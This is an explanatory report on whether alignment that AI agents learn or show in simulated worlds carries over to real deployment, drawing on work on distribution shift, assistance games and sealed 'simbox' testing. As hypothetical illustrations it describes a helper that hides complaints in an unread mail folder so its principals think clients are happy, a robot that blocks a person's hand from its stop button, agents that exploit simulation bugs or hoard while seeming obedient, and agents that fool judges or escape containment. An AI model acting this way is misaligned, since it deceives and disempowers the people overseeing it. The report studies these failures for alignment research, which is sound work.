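# Whether alignment learned in simulation transfers to the real world, and what would count as evidence

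## What the question is

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as moving a character through a game, editing files, sending messages or steering a robot. Developers train and test many agents in simulated environments, where the agents' actions have no real effects, and later deploy them in settings where their actions do. An agent is aligned with a person to the degree that it pushes the world in the direction that person would push it if they could, which is roughly the definition in Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. The person or agent whose wishes the AI ought to serve is its principal. The question in this report is whether alignment that an agent learned or showed in simulation transfers, meaning that it persists in deployment.

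This report uses one example throughout. The developers of a helper agent build several thousand game worlds, each with a character that is run by a simpler program and wants something. A farmer might want the well working before the dry season, or a hermit might want nobody near the hut. The wish is written in the world's code, which the helper cannot read, so the helper has to work out what the character wants by watching and asking questions. When the game ends, the code scores the helper only on how far the character's original wish came true, so the helper gains nothing by talking the farmer out of wanting a well. After millions of games, the helper is good at this, even in worlds it has never seen. The developers then give it to an accounting firm, where it has access to the mail, the files and the bank account. The helper now works for people, and no code records what they want.

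Parts of this agent exist. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that carries out a user's instructions across many 3D games. It sees only the screen and acts only through keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it works out that this means the red one and walks there. In Minecraft, which the team had kept out of its game training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. The team calls games a safe and scalable testbed and hopes to carry the skills over to robots. But SIMA 2 is told what its user wants, which the helper has to find out for itself. The completion rates also measure only what the agent can do for a user, not whether it would keep doing it if it had access to a bank account.

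### Training by reward

Training produces a policy, a rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the rule by hand. The blog Cold Takes describes machine learning as "searching over computer programs", and reward guides the search.

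Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe how this works for language models. The model gets a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader, usually another program, scores the model's attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Some widely used algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so with these the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score.

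That last detail matters a good deal here. Reward shapes behaviour only where behaviour makes a difference to the score. Let $w$ be a world, $P_{\text{train}}$ the distribution from which the developers draw their training worlds, and $R(\pi, w)$ the average score that policy $\pi$ earns in $w$. Training searches for a policy with a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_{\text{train}}}\,[R(\pi, w)].$$

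The accounting firm cares about something else:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_{\text{deploy}}}\,[U(\pi, w)],$$

where $P_{\text{deploy}}$ covers the situations the agent meets at work and $U$ measures how well it served its principals there. The two expressions differ in two places. $R$ may be a bad stand-in for $U$, in which case the agent can score well without helping anybody. The helper's games rule this out by construction, since the code holds the actual wish. What remains is the difference between $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{deploy}}$.

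### Why people want simulated environments

Game worlds are one kind of simulated environment. A text scenario is much simpler. The developer describes a situation in words (a shipping firm, a full inbox, an angry supplier) and the model writes what it does next, but the situation exists only as text. In a sandboxed computer network, the agent types real commands into real software on machines that the developers have cut off from everything outside. Much of what AI companies now buy for training resembles this last kind. Barber and Denain list copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, along with code repositories in which the agent must fix a bug so that the tests pass.

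Training in simulation is attractive partly because mistakes harm nobody. In ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, a report from the Finnish trade press, Vincent Mitchell of the company General Intuition points out that a self-driving car cannot learn to avoid collisions by repeatedly driving into a wall. In simulation, it can. Simulation is also fast. The robotics firm Figure said it gathered years' worth of simulated walking practice in a few hours, according to Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a post from a company that sells simulated worlds, adds that failures on physical hardware are slow to find and costly to recover from, while a simulated world is controllable and reusable.

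The biggest advantage of simulation for studying alignment is probably repeatability. A tester can save the moment when the helper first finds the miner's unlocked strongbox and run it a thousand times with small changes, which no one can do with the accounting firm.

Barber and Denain put the cost of a replica of an ordinary website at about $20,000, and of a good replica of something as complex as Slack at around $300,000. Simulations also have bugs, and agents trained on reward are good at finding them. Einsia AI (2026), announcing a set of 10,807 simulated environments for robots, warns that agents may pass through solid objects to collect a reward for a task they never did. This kind of cheating was the top concern among the people Barber and Denain interviewed.

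### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it later encounters. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that distribution shift causes many safety failures. He reasons that developers presumably wouldn't have deployed a system that did something terrible in training, so if it does something terrible in deployment, the likely cause is some difference between the two. He grants exceptions, such as a fault that was always present but too rare for anyone to catch.

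Even a small difference between training and deployment can hurt performance. Plaut cites work from 2018 on neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital. They did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital, even though the disease was the same.

More training data would have helped there, but Plaut's other example is harder to fix. A robot learns to make coffee on a counter that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. In deployment, there is also a vase on the counter. Breaking it could be bad, fine or even desirable, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. The developers can add vases to the training set, but the next kitchen may contain something else they left out, such as a sleeping cat. Plaut concludes that distribution shift is unavoidable for agents in the real world, partly because the world keeps changing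 and will contain things that did not exist during training.

More generally, two policies that act identically in every situation that can come up in training have exactly the same $J$, so reward cannot favour one over the other. Their values of $V$ can still differ as much as the deployment situations allow. For example, if none of the helper's games contained anything like a bank account, the helper's score never depended on what it would do with one.

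The helper may still behave well. Neural networks do not act at random in new situations, and they often act sensibly, as SIMA 2 did in games it had never played. Since the reward did not determine how the helper acts in new situations, its behaviour there depends on the structure of the network, what it had learned before, and which of several equally rewarded rules training happened to find first. Whether those influences favour the helper's principals is an empirical question.

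The example simplifies by treating training and deployment as separate phases. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the same assumption for clarity. An agent that kept learning at the accounting firm might correct some of its faults and might also pick up new ones.

### The agent, the method and the verdict

People who ask whether alignment transfers from simulation can mean quite different things by it.

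People who ask whether alignment transfers may mean the transfer of the trained agent itself. The developers copy the helper's weights from the game servers to the firm's computers and hope its disposition carries over. Figure moved a walking policy from a simulated robot to a physical one this way, and it worked "with no tweaks or changes".

They may mean the training method. In this case, the developers never release the helper trained in the games. They use the games to find out which method reliably produces helpful agents and which produces schemers, then apply the good method to a new agent that learns about the real world and real people. The method's tendency to produce helpful agents has to carry over. Cannell's essay mostly fits this meaning, since it proposes searching for designs of altruistic agents in sealed simulations.

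The question may also be about whether a test result transfers, in which case the simulation need not have trained anything. For example, a developer puts a finished language model through five hundred staged situations, sees it behave well and infers that it will behave well after release. That inference holds only if the staged situations resemble real ones in whatever respects affect the model's behaviour. If the model recognises that it is being tested, that alone can make the situations differ in a way that affects its behaviour.

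Any of these can hold without the others. The helper might be as decent at the firm as it was in the games, even though the tests that persuaded its developers were worthless. Or it might go wrong at the firm even though the recipe was sound, because the recipe needed human principals to learn from and was given the games' farmers and miners instead. Bad behavior in a game may also be better evidence about the real world than good behavior. A helper that robs the miner has shown that it is capable of robbery, but one that leaves the strongbox alone may have had no use for what was inside.

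### Failure of skill and failure of aim

If the helper goes wrong at the firm, it may be trying to help but lack the ability, or it may be able to help but be pursuing something else.

Robotics has many examples of failures of skill. Understanding AI explains that the simulation methods that taught robots to walk do badly at hammering a nail. The floor stays still, but a hammer shifts in the hand, and a slight error in the simulated friction produces a technique that fails with a real hammer. People are even harder to simulate. An AI assistant trained among simple game characters might misread a sarcastic email and pay an invoice that the sender was complaining about. Such failures can be expensive, but they are usually noticed, because the nail bends or the client calls.

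As an example of a failure of aim, suppose that characters in the helper's games always stopped making requests once they got what they wanted, and never stopped for any other reason. A policy of fulfilling wishes would then score the same as a policy of stopping requests. At the firm, the two policies lead to different behaviour. The helper discovers mail filters and starts sending clients' complaints to a folder that nobody opens, so the partners see an empty inbox and conclude that the clients are happy. The helper still reads, plans and handles the software as well as ever.

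Ngo and colleagues make the same distinction between capability misgeneralisation, in which a policy acts incompetently in new situations, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Without this condition, any incompetent failure could be mistaken for the pursuit of a different goal.

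Failures of aim are harder to notice than failures of competence because the agent still acts competently. They are also harder to fix by making the agent more capable. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but they also make it more effective at getting the wrong thing if the ratings are off. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that competent failures may therefore be more dangerous than incompetent ones, since the agent can use all its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

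The distinction is hard to draw in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often causes a failure of capability too, and that researchers cannot yet show conclusively that a given system learned a wrong goal. Plaut doubts that an agent's "true internal goal" is always a coherent notion. He prefers to ask whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others, though he still distinguishes an agent that tries to be safe and fails from one that doesn't try. Here, "aim" means only whatever outcome the agent's behaviour keeps bringing about across situations, when the agent could have brought about others.

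### The positions

The most optimistic view is that serving another agent's wishes is the same task in any environment, so an agent that has mastered it in enough simulated worlds can do it in the real one. Others would use simulations to find out which training methods produce aligned agents, and would not rely on releasing the agents trained there. An objection to both views is that the real world gives an agent options that no simulation contained, including power over the people it serves and the computers it runs on, and that good behavior without those options is poor evidence of how the agent would behave if it had them.

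## The case that obeying another agent does not depend on physics or appearance

On the optimistic view, serving someone means finding out what they want and bringing it about, whatever the work involves. A nurse and a locksmith do different tasks, but both serve their clients in this sense. If an agent learns to do this in simulation, moving it to the real world should change the details of its work but not its aim.

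### Scoring an agent by another agent's wishes

The helper's game worlds follow a plan that treats learning values as a skill. People have never written down human values precisely enough to program them into a machine. They had never written down what makes a good position in Go that precisely either, but AlphaGo, a program that learned from human games and then from playing itself, still beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Anyone can score a finished game of Go, though, while nobody knows how to score an agent on "human values". So the plan is to train the agent to serve whatever character it is with, across characters who want very different things, because a program can score how well it does this. An agent that gets good enough at this might then learn what people want, even though nobody could have written that down for it.

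How the helper treats the farmer depends on what the program scores. If it rewarded the helper for predicting what the farmer wants, the helper would gain by experimenting on him, for instance by locking him in the barn to see what he tries to save first. If it instead scores how far the farmer's wishes came true, the helper loses points for locking him in, provided the developers included not being locked in a barn among his wishes. The games score his original wishes, not his satisfaction at the end, so the helper also gains nothing by killing him to end his complaints.

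Some characters should care about how a thing happens as well as whether it happens. For example, a character might like rolling a boulder up a hill, over and over. A helper that jiggles the boulder back and forth across the summit could produce hundreds of "arrivals" a minute, but the character would hate it. The helper can learn from the games to avoid this, but only if the developers anticipated the problem and wrote the character's wish to rule it out.

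Supporters of the plan expect it to handle a problem that people have failed to solve with hand-written goals. For example, suppose a tea-making robot has a stop button, and its designers assign a value $T$ to finished tea and a value $S$ to being stopped. If $S < T$, the robot gains by keeping people away from the button. If $S > T$, it gains by pressing the button itself, or by doing something alarming enough that somebody else will. If $S = T$, it has no reason to make tea rather than switch itself off.

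Now suppose the robot's goal is to fulfil the wishes of the woman who asked for tea. She wouldn't want it to press its own button, because then she gets no tea. She also wouldn't want it to scare her into pressing the button, or to wrestle her when she reaches for it. All three strategies do poorly by her wishes, and nobody had to assign a value to pressing the button.

This is a good argument, but it depends on the robot's estimate of what she wants. A robot that was certain that she wanted tea and had reached for the button by mistake could conclude that blocking her hand would help her. Training discourages such certainty only if the simulated characters who reach for stop buttons usually want the robot to stop.

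### Instructions that only obedience explains

*Multi-agent safety*, an essay on training many agents together in large simulated worlds, begins by suggesting that very capable agents may emerge from worlds where they compete for something of no importance, such as virtual food. Competing could teach them general skills like planning and coalition-building, but it could also give them a desire to hoard, because hoarding is useful in nearly every such world. Rewarding them for useful work wouldn't fix this, because these worlds contain no useful work to reward.

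The essay's remedy is to have humans, or characters that stand in for them, give instructions inside the simulation, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with whatever else the agents have come to want. They can even be ones nobody would give in reality, such as telling an agent to burn its winter stores or flood a village it has just built.

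These orders are useful because they separate obedience from its rivals. Say an agent gets +1 for each instruction it carries out and −1 for each one it ignores, and let $D$ be the share of instructions that conflict with hoarding. An agent that obeys always averages 1. An agent that simply hoards, and obeys only when the order happens to suit it, averages

$$(1 - D) - D = 1 - 2D.$$

If no order ever conflicts with hoarding, $D$ is zero, both agents average 1, and reward cannot tell them apart. If three orders in ten conflict, the hoarder averages 0.4 and training pushes against it. Trainers would need orders that conflict with every motive they worry about, including motives they haven't thought of, which is a reason to make the orders strange and varied. (An agent that hoards secretly and obeys for as long as that pays would also average 1.)

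The essay's author uses "obedience" to mean following the spirit of an instruction, and accepts that an obedient agent may stop to ask what was meant. The author still prefers the word to "doing what people want", because an agent with that broader aim might act before anyone had asked it for anything. The helper in the game worlds has the broader aim. At the accounting firm, the difference might show on the first morning, when an obedient helper would wait for instructions and one with the broader aim might start reorganising the client files.

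According to the essay, obedience should carry over to new settings better than other lessons do because it relies on concepts that agents in a crowded world probably need anyway. An agent that deals with others all day has to understand that they have intentions and that their messages express those intentions. Obedience requires comparatively little beyond this understanding.

Training can be designed to add further pressure to obey. In one version, a planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker shares the planner's reward but never sees the instructions, and gets only short commands from the planner. The trainers change the instructions partway through, so the worker does badly if it stops listening once it thinks it knows the job. They also pair each worker with many planners, so that it doesn't merely learn the habits of one. If the worker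 sees less of the world than the planner, following orders will usually earn more reward than acting on its own judgement. Ideally, for any other goal the worker might have picked up, the training includes a world where pursuing that goal earns less than doing as the planner asks.

*Shaping safer goals*, the series of posts in which these ideas appeared, calls them speculative brainstorming and claims no confidence in any of them. A more recent essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, expresses the more optimistic belief that developers can build AI that follows both the words and the intent of instructions, but explicitly declines to argue for it.

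### What counts as another agent

All of this requires the trained system to recognize agents. *Half-baked alignment idea*, a forum post about raising AI systems in a simulated society that rewards cooperation, defines an agent in the discussion below it as anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions, and can help or harm you. Its author adds that things aren't really any different outside the simulation.

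The definition suits the argument because it does not depend on bodies, faces or language. A farmer in a game and a tax partner both meet it. In *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, the same author replaces the power to help or harm with predictable behaviour in the list of qualities, and says that all these qualities come in degrees. The author deliberately leaves intelligence off the list so that a very clever AI would go on respecting beings much less clever than itself.

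*Half-baked alignment idea* proposes giving the simulated agents random visible traits so that the AI doesn't learn to judge them by their looks. If half the characters are blue and colour has nothing to do with behaviour, the AI gains nothing by treating blue characters differently. With enough varied traits, an AI might learn to ignore appearance altogether and treat a human as one more agent with unfamiliar looks. The same hope underlies the comparison with robot hands that learn to handle real objects by practising in simulations with varied physics.

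### A policy in three parts

Let $e$ be an environment, such as a game or the accounting firm, and let $h$ be everything the agent has seen there so far. An agent that serves a principal has to do three jobs.

*Recognition*, $r_e$, turns what the agent has seen into a belief $b$ about who the principal is and what they want. Here $b(i,\theta)$ is the probability that the principal is $i$ and wants $\theta$.

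The *common rule*, $g$, turns that belief into a ranking of possible outcomes, with those that best fulfil the principal's wish at the top. If $u_\theta(o)$ measures how far outcome $o$ fulfils wish $\theta$, the rule gives each outcome the score

$$g(b)(o) = \sum_{i,\theta} b(i,\theta)\, u_\theta(o).$$

*Execution*, $x_e$, finds the next action that will lead to a highly ranked outcome. Altogether,

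$$\pi_e(h) = x_e\big(g(r_e(h)),\, h\big).$$

Recognition and execution both carry the subscript $e$ because they depend on what principals look like and how objects behave in that environment. The rule $g$ has no subscript because it doesn't refer to gravity, colour or people, although the wish it takes as input may concern specific things such as wells or invoices. The argument is that if training has installed $g$, then $g$ should work wherever the agent can recognise a principal and carry out the principal's wish.

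*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A user's feedback trains a separate model of what the user wants, and the agent then learns to score well according to that model. The optimistic argument goes further, claiming that an agent might learn from simulated principals *how to find out* what to achieve.

In one imaginary world, everything falls to the left and the inhabitants are coloured blobs. A green blob keeps pushing yellow ones towards a hollow, but they quickly slide away from it. The helper notices that the green blob resumes pushing after each interruption, concludes that it wants the yellow blobs in the hollow, and builds a barrier on the left side. In another world, a woman in a kitchen has dough on both hands and is looking at a bowl on the top shelf, so the helper should fetch her the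 bowl.

These two scenes have no image, movement or object in common. In the kitchen, the helper must learn that glass breaks, that things fall downwards, that the woman is a principal while the voice on the radio isn't, and what a raised eyebrow means. But it can keep the rule that the person's wish decides which outcome to aim for.

The agent might also keep some of its skill at recognizing what somebody wants. Some methods work almost anywhere, such as watching what people go back to after an interruption, noticing what they undo, and asking them when asking takes little effort. So recognition is only partly specific to the environment where it was learned, and the argument is probably a little stronger than the formula implies.

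### What the argument establishes and what it assumes

For the helper to serve the woman in the kitchen because of what it learned among the blobs, all of these have to be true:

- It is possible to define serving a principal without mentioning physics or appearance.
- The trained network represents the task at that level, and not as a large collection of tricks for particular worlds.
- In the real world, the network recognises people as its principals.
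- What it recognises as the principal's wish is what moves it to act.

The argument comes close to proving that the definition is possible. Researchers have a formal version, called an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on parameters $\theta$, such as a goal or a set of preferences, which only the human can see. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the score that the pair can expect as

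$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are what the human and the assistant do, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The states, the actions and the laws by which one state follows another are all blanks to fill in, and the definition works for blobs as well as for kitchens. It does assume that the human has a fixed $\theta$, which is generous to humans.

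We are assuming that the network represents the task this generally. One reason to expect this is that a single rule that works across thousands of very different worlds takes less machinery than thousands of separate tricks. But a network that had learned separate tricks for farmers, hermits and blobs would get the same reward as one that contains $g$ if both acted alike in training, and none of those tricks would help the woman in the kitchen.

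Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in a Minecraft game they built. A simulated player builds a house, and an assistant has to help without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Each correctly placed or removed block earned a point, and each mistake lost one. They first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns directly from reward. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, even though helping was the better policy. The team thinks this is because an untrained assistant's blocks were mostly wrong, so what it learned most clearly from the early rewards was to leave blocks alone.

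Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts what the human will do and which actions will earn reward, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. On houses it had never seen, the resulting assistant built about 27% of the structure, and the simulated player needed 158 actions instead of the 200 it needed alone. This is encouraging evidence that agents can learn to serve hidden wishes, but the programmers wrote the rule "pick what the shared reward favours" into the planner rather than leaving it for training to discover. *Finding Goals in the World Model* takes that approach further, using a hand-written search and a mathematical definition of agents and goals to pick out human values, though the proposal depends on research that nobody had yet done. Developers who build the rule in this way can assume much less about what the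 network represents and what drives its behaviour. The helper in the game worlds learns everything from reward, so it still requires those assumptions.

The AssistanceZero assistant practised on simulated principals, and its skill also worked with human ones. Real players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with its help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built a wall too high and the player knocked off one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. However, the simulated player was a program trained to imitate people, and the Minecraft world was the same in both cases. SIMA 2 moved to games it had never played, but its users told it what they wanted. To support the argument, a test would have to hide the user's wish and change the world at the same time, and neither team did this.

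A critic in the discussion of *Half-baked alignment idea* asks how the AI would tell an intelligent agent from a rock. The simulation could label its agents, but real people have no labels. If the AI works out the distinction for itself, it may settle on an odd one. Another exchange, under *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, considers ants, which respond to incentives and can be helped or harmed. An AI that counts ants as agents might delay a building project to protect a nest, while one that decides what counts as an agent by comparison with itself might eventually exclude humans along with ants.

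I think a bigger gap

 is that the definition picks out agents, while the helper has to pick out principals. At the accounting firm, the partners respond to incentives, communicate intentions and can do the helper good or harm. So does a fraudster who emails the firm a fake invoice, and so does a supplier's automated payment system. The definition doesn't settle whose wishes count. In *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, the author tries to give humans a special place by making some simulated agents "copyable", so that they can return after death, and others not. Every agent loses points when a non-copyable one dies. This marks humans out by something other than looks, which fits the argument nicely, but it tells the AI whom to protect and leaves open whom to obey.

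*Multi-agent safety* is more cautious on this point. It recommends that the commands in training come very clearly and directly from humans, so that the agents learn obedience *to us*. It compares this with evolution, which never got humans to care about spreading their genes as such, apparently because the idea was too abstract to become a motive. If that is right, an agent might learn to obey simulated planners of every shape and still have no motivation to obey a person. Appearance would then matter, at least enough that trainers should put some real people in the simulation.

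The argument assumes that the agent acts because the principal wants it to, but gives no independent support for this. A con artist is excellent at recognising what people want, and he would score as well as a sincere helper in any game where he had nothing to gain by swindling.

### The smoker who wants to quit

Even an agent with the right rule has to find out what its principal wants, and people often act against their own wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A helper that infers wishes from actions alone would make it easier for this person to keep smoking.

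The paper models the mistakes along with the preferences. Its simulated people can have false beliefs, and they discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward loses value steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. In a common version, a reward of size $r$ after a delay of $d$ days is worth $r/(1+d)$ today. Suppose a cigarette is worth 4 and the benefit of skipping it is worth 10 but arrives five days later. With the cigarette in hand, smoking is worth 4 and skipping it $10/6$, or about 1.7, so the smoker lights up. Ten days earlier, the same cigarette is worth $4/11$, or about 0.36, and skipping it $10/16$, or about 0.63, so the smoker sincerely plans to quit. A helper that knows about this discounting can explain both the plan to quit and the later decision to smoke.

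Supporters of simulated training can reply by filling the games with characters who regret their habits. For example, the code records that a character wants to quit smoking, and the helper loses points for buying them cigarettes.

The reply works up to a point. Suppose that the games contain two kinds of smoker, and both smoke daily and complain about it daily. One kind wants to quit. The other likes smoking and also likes complaining. Call their wishes $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. By Bayes' rule, after the helper has observed behaviour $h$,

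$$\frac{P(\theta_1 \mid h)}{P(\theta_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid \theta_1)}{P(h \mid \theta_2)} \cdot \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}.$$

Both kinds behave identically, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the helper's conclusion depends entirely on how common each kind was in the games. If the developers made nine in ten of these characters want to quit, the helper will be 90% sure that a complaining smoker at the accounting firm wants to quit, whatever the real proportion among accountants. Asking helps only if the two kinds would answer differently. The developers wanted an agent that could learn human values without anyone specifying them, but they specified some of those values when they chose how many characters of each kind to include.

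The 2015 paper acknowledges that a few actions often don't identify a single set of preferences, though its model can still produce the range of explanations that human observers give. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a limit that holds even without regret or confusion. It assumes only that the principal, who is still learning to act well, has "no regret", meaning roughly that its average results catch up with those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In general, an observer can then learn only which action the principal prefers in each state. If the farmer always ends up mending the well before the fence, the helper can learn that the well comes first but not by how much, so it can't tell whether he would give up a mule to save the well.

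The paper gets better guarantees for a principal who makes mistakes but chooses bad options less often the worse they are, which is known as Boltzmann rationality. The observer can then also estimate how strong the principal's preferences are, with an accuracy that depends on how often the principal visited each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational principal would have to know exactly how good every option is, and the paper notes that humans don't.

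Human assistants face the same ambiguity, so none of this is specific to simulation. They cope partly because they grew up among people and partly because they read what people write about themselves. Language models also learn from a great deal of human writing, so an agent built on one would know far more about smokers when it started at the accounting firm than the helper could learn from its games. That knowledge makes recognition easier, but it comes from the real world, not the simulation.

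### No score in the real world

With no code at the accounting firm to record what anyone wants, what teaches the helper about human wishes once it gets there?

The reply is that the helper doesn't need a reward to learn about a new principal. In the games, it worked out what the farmer wanted by watching and asking. The reward came only afterwards and affected how well it would do this the next time. At the firm, it can keep watching and asking without any change to its weights. The Minecraft assistant worked this way when it used the player's own action to correct the height of the wall.

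This seems to be a good answer for an agent that stays about as capable as it was in training. Critics raise the harder case of an agent meant to become much more capable than people. They argue that the developers can't safely train it that far inside the simulation, because nobody knows yet whether it is aligned. If the developers keep it too simple to model a human mind, it can't learn what humans want. So it has to leave the simulation with limited abilities and develop the rest outside, where no program scores it.

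Supporters suggest that the agent's own model of human wishes could take over the scoring from there. If the agent has learned how to learn values, it will keep improving that model as it learns about the world. But if the model is wrong somewhere, the agent will train itself towards the error, and will pursue the wrong thing more thoroughly as it becomes more capable. The partners at the firm can complain, but the agent will treat their complaint as one more observation and interpret it with the same faulty model.

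## The case for using simulated worlds to test training methods

The helper learned from a score that the accounting firm can't supply. Jacob Cannell's proposal in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* never uses such a score. He suggests raising societies of agents in sealed simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes (short for simulation sandboxes), and then using whichever design produced the most altruistic agents to train a new agent in the real world.

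Cannell compares testing training methods in simulated worlds to ordinary engineering. Carmakers crash simulated cars to find the design that does best, and only that design carries over to the real cars they build.

### The design under test

Cannell expects any highly intelligent agent to start out selfish. Nobody can reward every useful step of a childhood, so the agent needs a general drive to learn and to gain influence over its future, which he calls empowerment. To get anywhere it has to predict the agents around it, and in doing so it builds up a picture of what each of them wants. The design then has to make those wants matter to it. Cannell would do this by gradually replacing the selfish goal with a weighted average of what the agent believes the others want. In simplified form, its goal at age $t$ is

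$$U_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,E + \alpha_t \sum_i w_i\,\hat{u}_i,$$

where $E$ is the agent's own empowerment, $\hat{u}_i$ is its estimate of what agent $i$ wants, $w_i$ is how much agent $i$ counts, and $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0 in infancy to 1 in adulthood. If $\alpha_t$ climbs too early, the agent may never learn enough to understand anyone. If it climbs too late, the developers have a powerful selfish adult. Simboxes would let them try many schedules and see how the adults turn out.

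The agent's representation of what other people want could be anywhere among billions of connections, so the design also needs a way to find it. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem with crude inborn detectors. Babies are born with a detector for little more than a smiley face, which is enough to locate the much better face recognition that develops later. Developers could find the circuits that represent others' wants in some early simulated agents and build them into later ones as a guide. The real agent would then start with a detector tuned on simulated characters, so something learned in simulation would transfer after all.

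### Growing up in a simbox

The first simboxes could be text adventures in which a language model describes the world and the agents type what they do and say. Later ones would look more like Minecraft, and the most advanced would be detailed fantasy worlds where agents must cooperate and compete to survive.

The simulated worlds contain no computers and no concept of computation. Cannell argues that agents raised there would lack the ideas needed to suspect they are in a simulation, let alone plan an escape. He doesn't expect high intelligence to change this much. An Einstein born in a village in 400 BCE might have become another Plato, but would more likely have been a farmer.

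The developers still need to know how an agent would handle advanced technology, so the worlds have magic. Learning a spell is a hard intellectual puzzle, and agents have a practical reason to solve it. Spells can also represent particular technologies. A curse that levels a city could represent a nuclear weapon, and raising the dead could represent uploading, which means copying a human mind onto a computer.

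To test an agent's altruism, the developers need to put its interests in conflict with someone else's. For example, an apprentice wizard with a fever might have only one dose of medicine when a stranger arrives with a sick child. Panels of human judges would score what the apprentice does, and could also inspect its thoughts and search its memories. Cannell would train narrow AI programs to predict the judges' ratings so that the scoring can keep up with a growing population of agents.

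The apprentice never learns that anyone is watching, and its scores aren't used to train it, so it can't learn to behave well just to impress the judges. The helper, by contrast, was trained on every point it scored in its games. There is still some pressure to impress the judges, because the developers keep the designs that score well and drop the others. After enough rounds, they could end up with a design whose agents only look kind to the judges.

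Since every agent starts out selfish, a low altruism score in childhood doesn't count against a design. Cannell wants to evaluate agents many times, at different ages and levels of ability, to measure how their altruism changes as they become more capable.

### The winner's choice

In the final test, one agent acquires power over everyone. The winner can either rule forever and leave the others dead, or use a last piece of magic to bring them all back to life and empower them permanently, which would end its own life.

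In most tests, a selfish agent may behave well because it still needs other agents' goodwill. An agent that has seized power no longer needs anyone, so a test of how it behaves afterwards is much harder for a selfish agent to pass. Cannell judges the agent by that later behavior and doesn't count seizing power as a failure in itself, since an altruistic agent might do it to stop a worse one.

The losers also get a say. The developers copy them out of the simulation, living or dead, show them the worlds that different winners have made, and ask which one they want to live in. Cannell relates this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a rule from economics that holds each participant responsible for its effect on everyone else. In those terms, the altruism of agent $i$ is

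$$X_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[u_j(\text{with } i) - u_j(\text{without } i)\big],$$

the total amount by which the others are better or worse off because of it. The losers might catch a winner that fooled the judges, for example by resurrecting everybody into a world where they have to worship it.

### Why the agents should not expect judgement after death

Cannell considers religion a bigger problem than escape. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be kind. Say that helping a stranger costs the agent $c$, and that it gives probability $p$ to a paradise worth $r$ for those who help. A completely selfish agent will then help whenever

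$$p\,r > c.$$

If paradise lasts forever, $r$ is so large that a faint suspicion is enough to make selfish agents act like altruistic ones. The judges could look into the agents' minds to tell them apart, but Cannell thinks doing this for every important decision may take too many resources.

He would rather writers gave these worlds belief systems with no divine judgement, or with one unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for instance, reserved a special paradise for people who died by lightning or drowning, which gives nobody a reason to help others. He worries because people have come up with divine judgement repeatedly throughout history, but he takes some encouragement from Greek philosophy and Confucianism.

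Peter McCluskey, in *Blog post review*, suspects that Cannell overestimates how much AIs will resemble humans. He also thinks that religions like Christianity need larger populations than developers could feasibly simulate. He may be right about religion, but the inequality holds for any agent that thinks someone may be testing it and will reward good behaviour.

### One extra training run

Cannell estimates that simboxing could ideally require as little as one additional training run. Developers of an advanced AI will do many exploratory runs anyway. If they do all $N$ of those in simboxes, they need one final run in the real world, for a total of $N+1$. With 20 exploratory runs, that is 5% more runs.

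The estimate assumes that simulating a world takes little compute compared with running the minds in it, which is plausible for game-like worlds. It also assumes that developers learn as much about building a capable AI from a run in a fantasy world as from an ordinary run. If they learn less, they will need the ordinary runs as well.

### Realism and containment

McCluskey accepts much of the proposal. He is fairly confident that toy worlds can be rich enough to train human-level AI, and that researchers can prevent escapes if that is their top priority. He mainly worries that they will have other priorities too. A more realistic simbox gives a better test of alignment, but it also gives the agent more clues about the world outside.

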